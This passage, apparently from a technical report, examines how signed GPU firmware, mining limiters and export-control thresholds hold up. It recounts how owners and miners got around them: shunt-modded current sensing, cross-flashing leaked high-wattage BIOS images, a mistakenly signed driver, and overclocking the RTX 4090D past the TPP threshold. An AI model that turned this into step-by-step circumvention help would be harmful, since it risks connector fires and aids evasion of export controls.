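Altered current sensing carries the most serious physical risk because it disables a protection as well as a speed limit. The firmware can no longer detect when the card exceeds its power connector's rating, and a melting connector can start a fire. TweakTown's *ASUS ROG Astral GeForce RTX 5090 with shunt mod* reports that the overclocker who modified that card had earlier shown how a connector can melt when too much current flows through one of its six 12-volt wires.

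Owners who flashed or soldered their cards also lost the warranty or risked losing it. That mattered most to someone with one expensive card. A miner with hundreds of cheap ones could test new settings on a single card, accept the loss if it failed, and copy the settings to the rest if it kept working.

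## What did signed firmware change?

Owners could edit a VBIOS because the GPU could not detect that the image had been altered. In 2014 NVIDIA began selling GPUs that check a cryptographic signature on their firmware, and AMD followed a few years later. Owners largely stopped editing the VBIOS tables on new NVIDIA cards, and on several generations an open-source driver could not run the GPU at full speed. Owners could still copy a genuine image with a higher power limit from one card to another, because a signature shows only who approved the image and that it has not been changed since.

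### How a chip checks its firmware

A vendor signs firmware with a private key, which it keeps secret. The matching public key can verify signatures but not produce them, so the vendor can safely share it with everyone.

To sign an image, the vendor first runs it through a hash function, a calculation of the kind that miners repeat, which condenses any amount of data into a short number. Changing a single bit of the image gives a different number. In RSA, the method NVIDIA uses, both keys share a very large number n. The vendor raises the hash to a secret power d, and the chip reverses this with a public power e:

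signature = hash^d mod n

hash = signature^e mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. In a toy example with n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, suppose the image's hash is 4. The vendor calculates 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The chip cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. It also hashes the image, and because the result is 4 as well, it starts the firmware. If an owner raises the power limit in the image, the hash might change to 5. The old signature still gives 4, so the two values don't match and the chip doesn't start the firmware.

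The owner now needs a signature that gives 5. With n = 33, he could try every number and soon find 14. NVIDIA's n has 3,072 bits, or about 925 digits, so trying every number is hopeless. The known shortcut requires splitting n into its prime factors, which no existing computer can do for a number that long.

The program that does the checking also has to be out of the owner's reach, or he could simply replace it. NVIDIA therefore puts the first check in a boot ROM, a read-only memory that is part of the chip. The Linux kernel documentation describes the sequence on the Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and the RTX 30 gaming cards:

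1. The driver on the host computer loads a signed program into one of the chip's small controllers.
2. The controller's boot ROM verifies the signature. If it is valid, the program runs in "heavy-secure" mode, which has access to nearly everything on the chip.
3. That program verifies the firmware for the other controllers and starts it with fewer privileges.

The host can deliver the first program but generally cannot start the less privileged firmware itself. It also cannot interfere once the first program is running. Courbot, an NVIDIA engineer, describes a controller in heavy-secure mode in a Linux source code comment as a black box that the host cannot read or write to.

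Part of this system is in the VBIOS. Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that the VBIOS image includes a signed security program that runs after every reset and checks the firmware for other controllers, including the power-management controller. The program also reserves a protected area of the card's memory for power-management data, which only heavy-secure code can access. Administrator rights on the host therefore don't let an owner alter that data while the card is running.

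According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver on the newer Hopper and Blackwell chips sends the security processor a hash, a signature and the public key used to check them. The chip presumably compares that key with its own record. Otherwise an owner could generate a key pair, sign an edited image and supply the matching public key.

### What NVIDIA and AMD locked

On 26 September 2014, NVIDIA told the developers of an open-source driver that some functions of its Maxwell generation would work only with firmware signed by NVIDIA (Ritger, 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). This firmware runs on Falcon, the family of small controllers inside NVIDIA's chips. Few functions were restricted at first, but Ritger expected the list to grow with each generation.

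Ritger's message makes clear that NVIDIA's Falcon controllers existed before the GeForce 900 series and that the signature checks were new. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled by Groundbreaking* (2023) instead describes Falcon as a security processor that NVIDIA added with that series. Airlie's 2022 slides, *nouveau*, also date signed firmware to the second group of Maxwell chips, which NVIDIA used in most of the 900 series.

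Owners were still raising the power limits of Maxwell cards in March 2015. Uniko's Hardware, a Chinese-language overclocking site, says that editing firmware images effectively ended with the next generation, the GTX 10 series of 2016. The most likely explanation is that the first signature checks covered the controllers' programs but left most or all of the power tables unprotected. A signature protects only the data that the vendor includes in the hash, so a chip can have both secure firmware and an editable power limit.

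Ritger's only stated reason for the change was the direction the hardware was taking. HotHardware attributes the change to counterfeit cards and reports that the great majority of fakes disappeared afterwards, although the fraud never stopped completely. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images*, published in the month of the announcement, listed makers of knock-off cards and people who used software modifications to improve their cards among those affected.

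Security may have been another motive, because malicious firmware on a graphics card could attack the host computer. But one developer of the open-source driver, quoted in Softpedia's *Nvidia in Hot Linux Water Again as It Blocks Access for Nouveau*, called the restrictions "excessive" for that purpose. Whether or not NVIDIA intended it, signing also protected its prices by making it much harder to give a cheap card the settings of an expensive one.

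Signed firmware blocked VBIOS modding for years. TechPowerUp wrote in 2023 that NVIDIA had "effectively killed" the practice over the previous decade, and that a popular editing program was no longer in development. Uniko's Hardware notes that no equivalent editor appeared for the generations after Maxwell. HotHardware adds that overclocks of 25% or more had become practically impossible. GPU Boost probably also contributed to that decline in overclocking, because it already uses much of the headroom that owners once had to find themselves.

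AMD's first widely reported check was weaker. In December 2016, AMD released a driver that would not work with edited BIOS images on Polaris cards, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD BIOS Signature Check re-enabled with ReLive, Locks out Polaris BIOS Modders* (2016). The check was in the driver, which runs on a computer the owner controls, and the card itself would still start from an edited image. Seven months later, miners were still reporting higher hash rates from Polaris cards with edited memory timings.

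AMD then moved verification into the chip. Its GPUs have contained a dedicated security controller, the Platform Security Processor, since the Vega generation of 2017, according to *AMD pitfalls* in the Unofficial Libreboot Documentation. An owner of an MI50, a Vega-based data-centre card, complained in the Outhawk post *How to disable Amd Bios Protection/Security Check RSA Key* that the card would accept neither an edited image nor one for a related model. It is unclear from this single forum post whether the chip or the flashing program rejected the images.

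### The driver that could not raise the clock

Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA cards, provides the clearest evidence of how well signed firmware can hold down a GPU's speed. Its developers began in 2007 and worked out how the hardware behaved mostly by experiment, with little help from NVIDIA. An NVIDIA card starts at a low clock, and software has to raise it. In September 2016, Herbst reported that Nouveau could change the core clock on most cards up to Maxwell.

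The developers had written their own firmware for some of the controllers, but newer chips would not run it where they required a signature. Cooling was one of the first obstacles. According to Nouveau's status page, the driver cannot control the fan on the GTX 900 series without signed firmware, so anyone who wanted to raise the clock would need to connect a fan that the GPU did not control. Herbst's method of switching off the clock in idle circuits, which cut power by up to 25%, also did not work on chips that required the secure start-up sequence.

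The developers foresaw some of this. Skeggs, then a leading Nouveau developer, called the change "inconvenient and frustrating" in his reply to NVIDIA's announcement (*NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, 2014) and asked whether NVIDIA might supply crippled firmware. Ritger saw no benefit in that and thought it best to publish the same files NVIDIA's own driver used. He also expected the Nouveau developers to find any holes in the signature scheme.

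Neither expectation came true for the affected cards. The first signed files for the 900 series arrived in February 2016, almost 17 months after the announcement, and Courbot (2016), in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau* apologized for the delay. The package, part of which NVIDIA had built specially for Nouveau, could start only the graphics engine, and the controller that manages power remained unusable. The developer quoted by Softpedia had spent a long time looking for a practical way to run the graphics engine without signed firmware and had not found one.

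The pattern continued with the GTX 10 series. *Nouveau Status update* (2017), a short talk at XDC, reports that NVIDIA released the graphics firmware about a year after the first cards and still had not released firmware for power management, so Nouveau could not control the fan or the clock. NVIDIA's main contact for the project had left the company, and most of the developers' important requests went unanswered.

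With signed firmware, most NVIDIA cards always ran at their minimum clocks under Nouveau and were slower than some integrated GPUs, according to Ekstrand's *Introducing NVK* (2022). The project also lost developers. Airlie's slides from the same year list one full-time developer and give the inability to raise the clock as one reason further work on the driver was hard to justify.

NVIDIA itself solved this problem, starting with the Turing generation of 2018, which includes the RTX 20 cards. These chips have a GPU System Processor, whose firmware handles nearly all power management, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*. A driver therefore no longer needs its own code for changing the clock. NVIDIA allows Linux distributors to supply the firmware, and Corbet (2023) reports in *A Nouveau graphics driver update* that Nouveau can run cards at full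 speed with it.

The new arrangement has drawbacks for the developers. Each device needs two firmware files of 20 to 30 MB. Many of the firmware's commands are undocumented, and NVIDIA can change them between versions. The chip still rejects unsigned code, so Nouveau can run these cards at full speed only because NVIDIA publishes firmware that allows it.

Older cards have no such processor. *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* (Ekstrand, April 2025) reported that most cards of those three generations were "stuck forever at boot clocks". The oldest had gone on sale more than ten years earlier.

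The Nouveau case is strong evidence for one particular design, in which the cards start slowly and only signed firmware can speed them up fully. The people trying to speed them up were experts who owned the cards and had complete control of the host computers. However, ordinary owners who wanted full speed could install NVIDIA's driver for free, so few people had a financial reason to attack the signature check. The case therefore does not show how long the check would have resisted a well-funded effort.

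### Genuine images on the wrong cards

A gamer who wants a higher power limit doesn't need to edit the BIOS if a vendor has already signed an image with that limit. Board makers put the same NVIDIA GPU on boards with different coolers, power circuits and limits. One RTX 5080 may have a fixed limit of 360 W, while other models allow about 400 W and Gigabyte's allow 450 W, according to Uniko's Hardware. Writing Gigabyte's image to the 360 W card would raise its limit by 25%, if the card works with it. By the cube law, that would allow up to 8% more clock speed.

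The chip accepts the image because the signature is valid. According to an anonymous reader's comment on OSnews, cards of the same generation share a signing key, and the chip's start-up check does not test whether an image belongs to the card's model. This is a weak source for how NVIDIA's keys work, but it fits well with what owners have managed to do with their cards.

TechPowerUp suggested this kind of cross-flashing early in the signed era. As soon as NVIDIA's flashing program, NVFlash, gained support for the RTX 20 series, the site pointed out that cards had different power limits and that owners might gain speed by flashing another card's BIOS image.

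It became spectacular with the RTX 5090, most versions of which have a limit of 600 W. In 2025 and 2026, images that Asus and MSI had made for extreme overclocking found their way onto the internet, and owners tried them on other models:

| Image made for | Power limit in the image | Reported result on other RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Asus ROG Matrix | 800 W | Clocks 100 to 200 MHz above NVIDIA's official figure; several models incompatible |
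| MSI Lightning Z | 1,000 W | About 700 W of real power on an Asus card, with no matching gain in speed |
| Asus ROG Astral RTX 5090 D | 2,001 W | A limit of 1,600 W on a Gigabyte card, and one fan stopped |
| MSI Lightning Z | 2,500 W | Some owners flashed it successfully, with no speed results at first |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Asus tempts fate, unleashes 800W "XOC" vBIOS for its $4,000 ROG Matrix*, the second from HotHardware's *Modder Unleashes MSI RTX 5090 1000W Power BIOS On Other Graphics Cards*, the third from TweakTown's *GIGABYTE RTX 5090 works with leaked ROG Astral RTX 5090 XOC BIOS*, and the fourth from Khan's *After 800W And 1000W BIOS Files, MSI RTX 5090 Lightning Z 2500W*.

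The gains were small for the same reason as in earlier years. Going from 600 to 800 W is a one-third increase in power, which by the cube law allows at most about 10% more clock speed. The reported gain of 100 to 200 MHz is 4% to 8% of the card's official boost clock of roughly 2,400 MHz.

Differences between boards caused most of the failures. The ROG Matrix image is built for three fan channels. It worked on a Gigabyte model with the same arrangement and on liquid-cooled cards with no fans to control, but not on cards with two channels. On the Asus card with MSI's 1,000 W image, software reported more than 1,300 W while a meter on the power connector showed about 700 W. The image was probably misreading the board's sensors. This may have slowed the card, because the control loop would have lowered the clock in response to the false reading.

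The physical risk outweighs the benefit for most owners. MSI's Lightning Z has two power connectors, each with its own voltage regulators. Most RTX 5090s have a single connector, which is rated for 600 W and has a record of melting.

These mismatches sometimes prevented an image from working, but nobody designed them as security measures. A chipmaker could stop cross-flashing by including a model number in the signed image and having the chip compare it with one burned into its fuses. As long as the chip checks only the signature, the highest limit in any board maker's signed image is available to every card that can run that image.

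### The flashing tools of August 2023

In August 2023, two hobbyists released separate tools that could write BIOS images to NVIDIA cards that NVIDIA's own program would have refused. According to TechPowerUp, the tools could write altered images to cards up to the RTX 20 series. On the RTX 30 and 40 series they could only cross-flash, so the image still had to be genuine and unaltered. The news nevertheless spread that the signature lock had been broken.

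Cross-flashing let some owners of the newer cards raise the voltage or power limit. NVIDIA had lowered the maximum voltage on later RTX 4090s from 1.1 to 1.07 volts, and installing an image from an earlier card restored the 1.1-volt maximum. An owner of NVIDIA's own version of a card could also install another maker's image with a higher power limit.

Two different checks stand between an edited image and a running card:

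- The flashing program on the host computer decides whether to write the image to the VBIOS chip. It can compare the image with the card's model and maker as well as check the signature.
- The GPU's own security code decides, each time the card starts, whether to run the firmware it finds there.

The 2023 tools bypassed the flashing program's check. TechPowerUp inspected both and found they were copies of NVFlash with only a few changes. A modified program on the host can write data that the original would have rejected, but it cannot change the boot ROM or produce a valid signature. The OSnews reader made the same distinction and quoted one tool's developer, who did not think at the time that it could install modified images.

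If the reports of altered images on the RTX 20 series and older cards are accurate, the start-up check on those generations must have missed at least some changes to the tables, and part of the enforcement must have come from the flashing program. TechPowerUp and HotHardware reported the use of altered images as a new capability within days of the release, but neither published tests of an edited card. The tools did not give people a general way to run their own firmware. If they had, the Nouveau developers could have used their own power-management code on the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards, but those cards were still running at their start-up clocks in 2025.

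Signed firmware restricted the RTX 50 series in 2025 much as it had the previous two generations. Uniko's Hardware reported early that year that NVFlash 5.867 supported the new cards but accepted only images signed by NVIDIA or a board maker. Owners could raise a power limit by installing another maker's image but not by editing their own. The high-limit images that circulated in late 2025 and 2026 came from Asus and MSI, which is consistent with that report.

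| NVIDIA cards | Edited VBIOS image | Raising the clock with Nouveau |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 900 series | Worked at first, despite signed controller firmware | Not possible on most cards |
| GTX 10 series | Blocked from 2016; reportedly possible with the 2023 tools | Not possible on most cards |
| RTX 20 series | Blocked at first; reportedly possible with the 2023 tools | Possible since Linux 6.7, through NVIDIA's firmware |
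| RTX 30 and 40 series | Still blocked after the 2023 tools | Possible since Linux 6.7, through NVIDIA's firmware |
| RTX 50 series | Blocked in 2025 | Through NVIDIA's firmware |

### More speed with the firmware intact

A signature check covers only the firmware, so it cannot detect physical changes to the board's current sensing. According to Wccftech, such changes were the only way to reach 800 W on an ordinary RTX 5090 until the ROG Matrix firmware image appeared.

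Some owners combined the two methods. Club386's *This Modder gave their Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 a 200W power boost* describes a modder who installed the 800 W image on an Asus Astral card and also altered the board. Other Astral owners had complained that the image did not work on their unmodified cards. Physical changes can therefore remove the incompatibilities that keep a genuine image from running on a board it was not made for.

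Owners can also set a power limit, clock offset or memory speed through the driver, because the signed firmware accepts these settings and changing them does not alter the firmware image. Ethereum miners could therefore tune RTX 30 cards, and gamers can still undervolt theirs with a positive clock offset.

A vendor that wanted signed firmware to hold a card to a certain speed would have to restrict these commands too. NVIDIA has done so in some cases, for example by allowing only negative offsets in nvidia-smi.

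Some persistent settings lie outside the firmware image. The security processor on Hopper and Blackwell chips manages configuration values that software can change without new firmware. These include memory error correction and a mode that protects data from the host. The chip stores the values and applies them at later start-ups. Anyone assessing such a chip would need to know who can change each value, because a valid firmware signature does not show this.

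### The key and the 2022 theft

Firmware signing depends on the private key staying secret. Anyone who had the key for a generation of GPUs could edit the power limit in an image, sign the result and install it on every card that trusted that key. A correctly working boot ROM would accept the image because its signature would be valid.

This looked like a real possibility in early 2022, when a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and took what it said was a terabyte of data. The group published about 20 GB, including two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Criminals soon used the certificates to sign malware so that it appeared to come from NVIDIA.

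The keys for stolen code-signing certificates serve a different purpose from the keys that protect GPU firmware. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) explains that a code-signing certificate identifies the publisher of software and shows that nobody has tampered with it. Windows checks this for drivers and programs before running them. A GPU's boot ROM checks firmware against NVIDIA's firmware keys, so a Windows certificate would be of no use there.

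The published files did not show that Lapsus$ had a firmware signing key, and the group's demands suggest that it didn't have one. According to Venafi, Lapsus$ threatened to publish a folder of hardware data unless NVIDIA issued new firmware for the whole RTX 30 series without the limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining. With the signing key, the group could have tried to make that firmware itself. The demand is only indirect evidence, because the group may have had the key but lacked the engineering skill, or preferred to put pressure on NVIDIA in public.

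Later events also suggest that the signing key for RTX 30 firmware did not leak. Seventeen months after the theft, the new flashing tools still could not put altered images on RTX 30 cards. A leaked key would have made this straightforward, and many overclockers would have used it. A thief could have kept a key private, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

Trust in a signing key is also hard to withdraw once the key has leaked. Both stolen certificates had already expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Security specialists quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to add them to a list of revoked certificates, which Windows checks before loading a driver. Sophos later described one of them as revoked, and noted that revocation usually happens only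 after someone has found malware and reported it to Microsoft.

Withdrawing a GPU firmware key would be harder. Microsoft can send a new list to computers whose owners want protection from malware, but a GPU owner who wanted a higher power limit would have reason to refuse the equivalent update. NVIDIA also cannot rewrite the boot ROM in a chip it has already sold, so the chip would have to be built with a way to reject old keys, such as spare fuses that new firmware could burn. Even then, a card would keep accepting the stolen key if its owner never updated it.

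A vendor also has to keep signed firmware with high power limits from leaking. Overclockers did not need a stolen signing key to get limits of 800, 1,000 and 2,500 W, because Asus and MSI had produced validly signed firmware with those limits for a few expensive cards. Once a copy was public, anyone with a compatible card could use it, because the chip would accept its signature.

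## How well did firmware limits hold on mining-limited and export cards?

Signed firmware stopped most owners from editing the power and clock tables on their cards, but few of them would have earned much by breaking it. People had stronger reasons to try with two later kinds of card. In 2021, while mining paid well, NVIDIA began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they mined Ethereum. From 2022 it sold slower versions of its GPUs in China, because US export law restricted the full versions.

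### A limit for one kind of program

During the mining boom of 2020 and 2021, gamers struggled to find graphics cards to buy. In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at only half its unrestricted speed, hoping to leave more cards for gamers (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

A power cap or clock lock could not have halved the Ethereum hash rate without ruining the card for games, because mining needed so little core speed. NVIDIA therefore needed a limiter that could detect mining and slow only that. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that the limiter acted when it detected specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm. One of these may have been the memory traffic, since few games spend all their time on scattered 128-byte reads.

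An owner could have removed a limiter that existed only in the driver by installing an edited driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes NVIDIA as describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS that would stop users from removing the limiter. Smith explains that the handshake relied on signature checks for both the driver and the BIOS, so the card would reject an edited driver.

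### The driver that NVIDIA signed by mistake

The limit on the RTX 3060 lasted about a month. In March 2021 NVIDIA released a development driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. The driver went to software developers and to members of Microsoft's Windows Insider programme, who test early versions of Windows.

The Japanese site PC Watch first reported that miners could restore the card's speed with a modified driver and BIOS. The German site HardwareLuxx then found that they needed only the new driver and could leave the BIOS alone. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) gives the results:

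| Driver and BIOS | Million hashes per second |
|---|---|
| Earlier driver, with the limiter | 21.7 |
| The modified driver and BIOS | 35 |
| Driver 470.05 with the BIOS left alone | Over 41 |

At 8,192 bytes per hash, the memory traffic rose from about 178 billion to 336 billion bytes per second.

NVIDIA withdrew the driver, which it said had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", but many people already had copies. The driver had no expiry date, and every RTX 3060 accepted it because it carried a valid NVIDIA signature. All earlier drivers for the card had contained the limiter. In a reply to a reader, Smith called the release a mistake that NVIDIA could never undo.

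NVIDIA could have given later cards a VBIOS that rejected old drivers, but owners of existing cards had good reason to refuse a VBIOS update that did the same, just as device owners do when an update revokes a leaked signing key.

The driver still enforced part of the limiter by checking the width of the card's PCIe link, its data connection to the host computer. Graphics cards in gaming PCs normally have a wide link, while mining machines often connect many cards through narrow ones. HardwareLuxx also found that in a computer with several RTX 3060s, only the primary card ran at full speed. bit-tech wondered whether NVIDIA had deliberately removed the limit for single cards and kept it for mining machines, but NVIDIA's explanation contradicts this.

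Another reason large miners gained less from the mistake is that the driver was for Windows, and according to Smith, industrial miners preferred Linux. Owners of one or two cards probably gained the most. They could earn about $5 a day in profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060.

### Mining programs that got past the limiter

NVIDIA put similar limiters on other RTX 30 cards, under the name Lite Hash Rate. Miners had no faulty driver for these cards, so they worked on the mining software instead. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* describes three stages:

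- NBMiner, a mining program, raised the Ethereum hash rate to about 70% of the unrestricted figure.
- Miners used the rest of the card's capacity by mining a second cryptocurrency at the same time. This would work if the limiter reacted only to Ethereum.
- In 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that restored the full Ethereum hash rate on at least one card.

The card, an RTX 3080 Ti, went from 85–88 million hashes per second, about three-quarters of its full rate, to 117 million. This last step raised a miner's output by roughly a third.

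Some owners of limited RTX 3060s reported no improvement with the new software, which unlocked cards only for Ethereum's algorithm. Miners looking for a way round the limiter also risked installing malware that criminals had disguised as unlocking tools.

The limiter had some effect. Before the NiceHash release, owners of most limited cards lost about 30% of their Ethereum hash rate unless they also mined a second currency. The full unlock came after mining had become less profitable, and Ethereum stopped paying miners later that year. However, the limiter failed in stages even though NVIDIA had said users could not remove it, and NVIDIA itself caused the first failure.

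### Which parts failed

The limiter combined several protections, which fared differently:

| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Signature checks on the driver and VBIOS | No public sign that anyone forged a signature |
| NVIDIA's control over what it signed and released | Failed with driver 470.05 |
| Withdrawing a signed driver | Not possible for cards already sold |
| Detecting Ethereum mining | Partly defeated by NBMiner, and fully by NiceHash on some cards |
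| Checking the PCIe link | Still worked with driver 470.05 |

The mining programs probably did not succeed by using edited firmware, because even the flashing tools of August 2023 could not put altered images on RTX 30 cards. Miners had more money at stake than the developers of the Nouveau driver, so the record of the mining cards is somewhat better evidence than Nouveau's that the signatures were hard to break. It is not a full test, though, because miners had easier options than attacking the cryptography.

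Detection was the weakest part of the design. NVIDIA had to recognise every version of an Ethereum miner without slowing any game, while mining software developers could keep changing their programs and testing them on their own cards. Once one developer succeeded, everyone else could download the result. A clock limit avoids this problem because it applies to every program.

### "Programmable" chips in the 2022 export rule

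US export controls set a threshold, and a chipmaker that wants to sell in China without a licence has to design a product that stays below it.

The first threshold of this kind for AI chips came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export-control rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip if it met two conditions:

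1. It could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary memory chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
2. Its arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.

The A100 met both thresholds. Its 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers give it a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate is 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version for China with the transfer rate lowered to 400 gigabytes per second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*.

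The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. If NVIDIA had slowed the A100's links with a setting that the buyer could change back, the chip would still have needed a licence. An NVIDIA spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2022) said that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The company also told AI Business that the hardware ensured this (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*).

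The word "programmable" applied only to the transfer rate. For arithmetic, the rule counted the theoretical maximum speed with every unit working at once, which was assumed to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

The A800's limit failed without any tampering because NVIDIA had reduced only the speed of communication between chips, not their arithmetic speed, so the product was still very useful for AI. Fortune (2023) describes the change as a clever tweak and a fresh label. It had helped NVIDIA protect a business in which it had expected $400 million in quarterly sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule could train AI models almost as well as those it covered. In October 2023, the bureau removed the transfer-rate condition and the word "programmable" from the definition of controlled chips.

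### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule renamed the arithmetic score total processing performance, or TPP, and defined it more carefully:

TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second, in trillions × bit length

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-add counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip has different scores in different number formats, the highest one counts. Speed-ups from sparsity do not count.

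Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on the same scale. An H200's rated speeds for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers both give a TPP of about 15,830 (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8), more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic, if it uses a modern transistor design. The Bureau added it so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many smaller chips. In the 2023 version, the thresholds were:

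| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Data-centre, upper tier | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Data-centre, lower tier | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Data-centre, lower tier | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Gaming chips that scored below 4,800 were exempt, whatever their density. Above that score, exporters could still use a licence exception, but for China they first had to notify the Bureau, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

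### The RTX 4090D: fewer cores at the same clock

The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card in 2023, was above the threshold. NVIDIA rates it at about 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so its TPP is about 5,285. It has 16,384 CUDA cores, the general-purpose arithmetic units that NVIDIA counts in its specifications, and an official boost clock of 2,520 MHz. Tensor cores do the AI arithmetic, but every SM contains the same number of each, so the CUDA cores can stand in for both:

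660.6 trillion ÷ (16,384 × 2,520 million) = 16 operations per core per cycle

For China, NVIDIA made the RTX 4090D. Peddie, in *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*, lists 14,592 cores, the same 2,520 MHz boost clock and a power rating of 425 W instead of 450 W. That is 10.9% fewer cores, although Peddie gives the reduction as 12.8%. Its score is:

TPP = 14,592 cores × 16 operations × 2,520 million cycles per second × 8 bits ≈ 4,707 trillion

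The card is 2% below the threshold. Since the score is proportional to the clock, a slightly faster clock would use up the margin:

| Card | Clock | TPP at that clock |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2,520 MHz (official) | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090D | 2,520 MHz (official) | 4,707 |
| RTX 4090D | 2,570 MHz | 4,800 |
| RTX 4090D | 3,045 MHz (overclocked) | 5,687 |

Mujtaba's *Overclocked NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D GPU Matches The RTX 4090 FE* reports that NVIDIA did not allow board makers to sell the RTX 4090D with a factory overclock, probably for this reason. A card advertised at 2,600 MHz would have had a TPP of 4,856.

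Owners could overclock the card themselves, and on at least one model they could raise the power cap that Peddie had thought might prevent this. HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, used Asus's software to raise the power limit of an Asus ROG Strix RTX 4090D from 425 to 600 W. Mujtaba reports that the extra power made little difference by itself. HKEPC then added 200 MHz to the core clock and raised the memory speed. The card reached 3,045 MHz, drew up to 558 W and gained 9.3% in a graphics benchmark, which put it ahead of NVIDIA's own RTX 4090.

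The card may have exceeded 2,570 MHz even before the overclock. If the offset raised the clock by its full 200 MHz, the card would have run at about 2,845 MHz without it, equivalent to a TPP of 5,314. Raising the power limit had little effect, which supports this estimate because it suggests that the original limit was not holding the clock down much. GPU Boost exceeds the official boost clock when conditions allow.

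These were graphics tests, and heavy work on the tensor cores might have forced the clock lower. Mujtaba also did not know how many other models had an adjustable power limit, and the Asus card cost about 30% more than the basic RTX 4090D. Even so, the two parts of NVIDIA's reduction held up very differently. The overclock restored none of the missing cores, but a free program and a clock offset made up for them. A buyer could also make up for them by buying more cards, and Peddie thought data centres could install about 12% more.

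### The RTX 5090D: the same cores with a lower AI rating

NVIDIA took a different approach with the next-generation RTX 5090D. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that the card has the same 21,760 cores and the same base and boost clocks as the RTX 5090, but an AI rating of 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352 trillion.

Those ratings are for 4-bit numbers and include the doubling for sparsity. The TPP follows from halving the rating and multiplying by four:

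RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The second figure matches the TPP that Tom's Hardware gives for the card, 50 points below the threshold. The card also depends on the exemption for gaming chips. Its chip area is about 744 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 6.4, so a data-centre product with the same score would have needed a licence.

The approach spared gamers. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* lists graphics scores for both generations at factory settings, from which this comparison follows:

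| Measure | RTX 4090D as a share of RTX 4090 | RTX 5090D as a share of RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 89% | 71% |
| Time Spy Extreme (graphics) | 88% | 101% |
| Fire Strike Ultra (graphics) | 89% | 102% |
| Port Royal (graphics) | 84% | 102% |

Removing cores slowed graphics and AI work by similar amounts. The RTX 5090D lost 29% of its rated AI speed but no graphics speed, so its limit must act specifically on AI arithmetic.

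NVIDIA has not explained how the limit works. Before the card went on sale, a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell described a limiter that engaged about three seconds after detecting AI or mining work. The user also said that owners could not change the card's power limit, overclock it or use it with other GPUs. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign that NVIDIA relied heavily on the driver or firmware, and compared the limiter with the mining limiter.

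The post is weak evidence. It came from one anonymous user, possibly with an early driver, who also reported that the limiter did not affect generative AI. That would be a strange omission in a limiter meant to satisfy rules about AI chips. If the card does rely on detection, software could try to disguise AI work, as miners disguised mining, but this would not get around a limit built into the tensor cores.

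Tony Yu, the general manager of Asus China, ran an RTX 5090D at 3.4 GHz, much faster than its official clock, which qualifies the claim that owners cannot overclock the card. The card drew about 1,000 W, and its graphics scores rose by up to 16%. Yu cooled it with liquid nitrogen and altered the board, probably its current sensing. He may also have had firmware that ordinary buyers could not get, because Asus makes the card and made the 2,001 W BIOS image for it that later leaked. His result therefore doesn't prove that customers can run the chip that fast.

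Tom's Hardware gives only graphics scores for this overclock. Whether the AI speed rose as well depends on how NVIDIA built the limit:

- If each tensor core completes fewer operations per cycle than on an RTX 5090, AI speed still rises with the clock. At 3.4 GHz the card would have a TPP of about 6,700, the same as an RTX 5090 at its official clock. An increase of just over 1%, or about 25 MHz, would be enough to pass 4,800.
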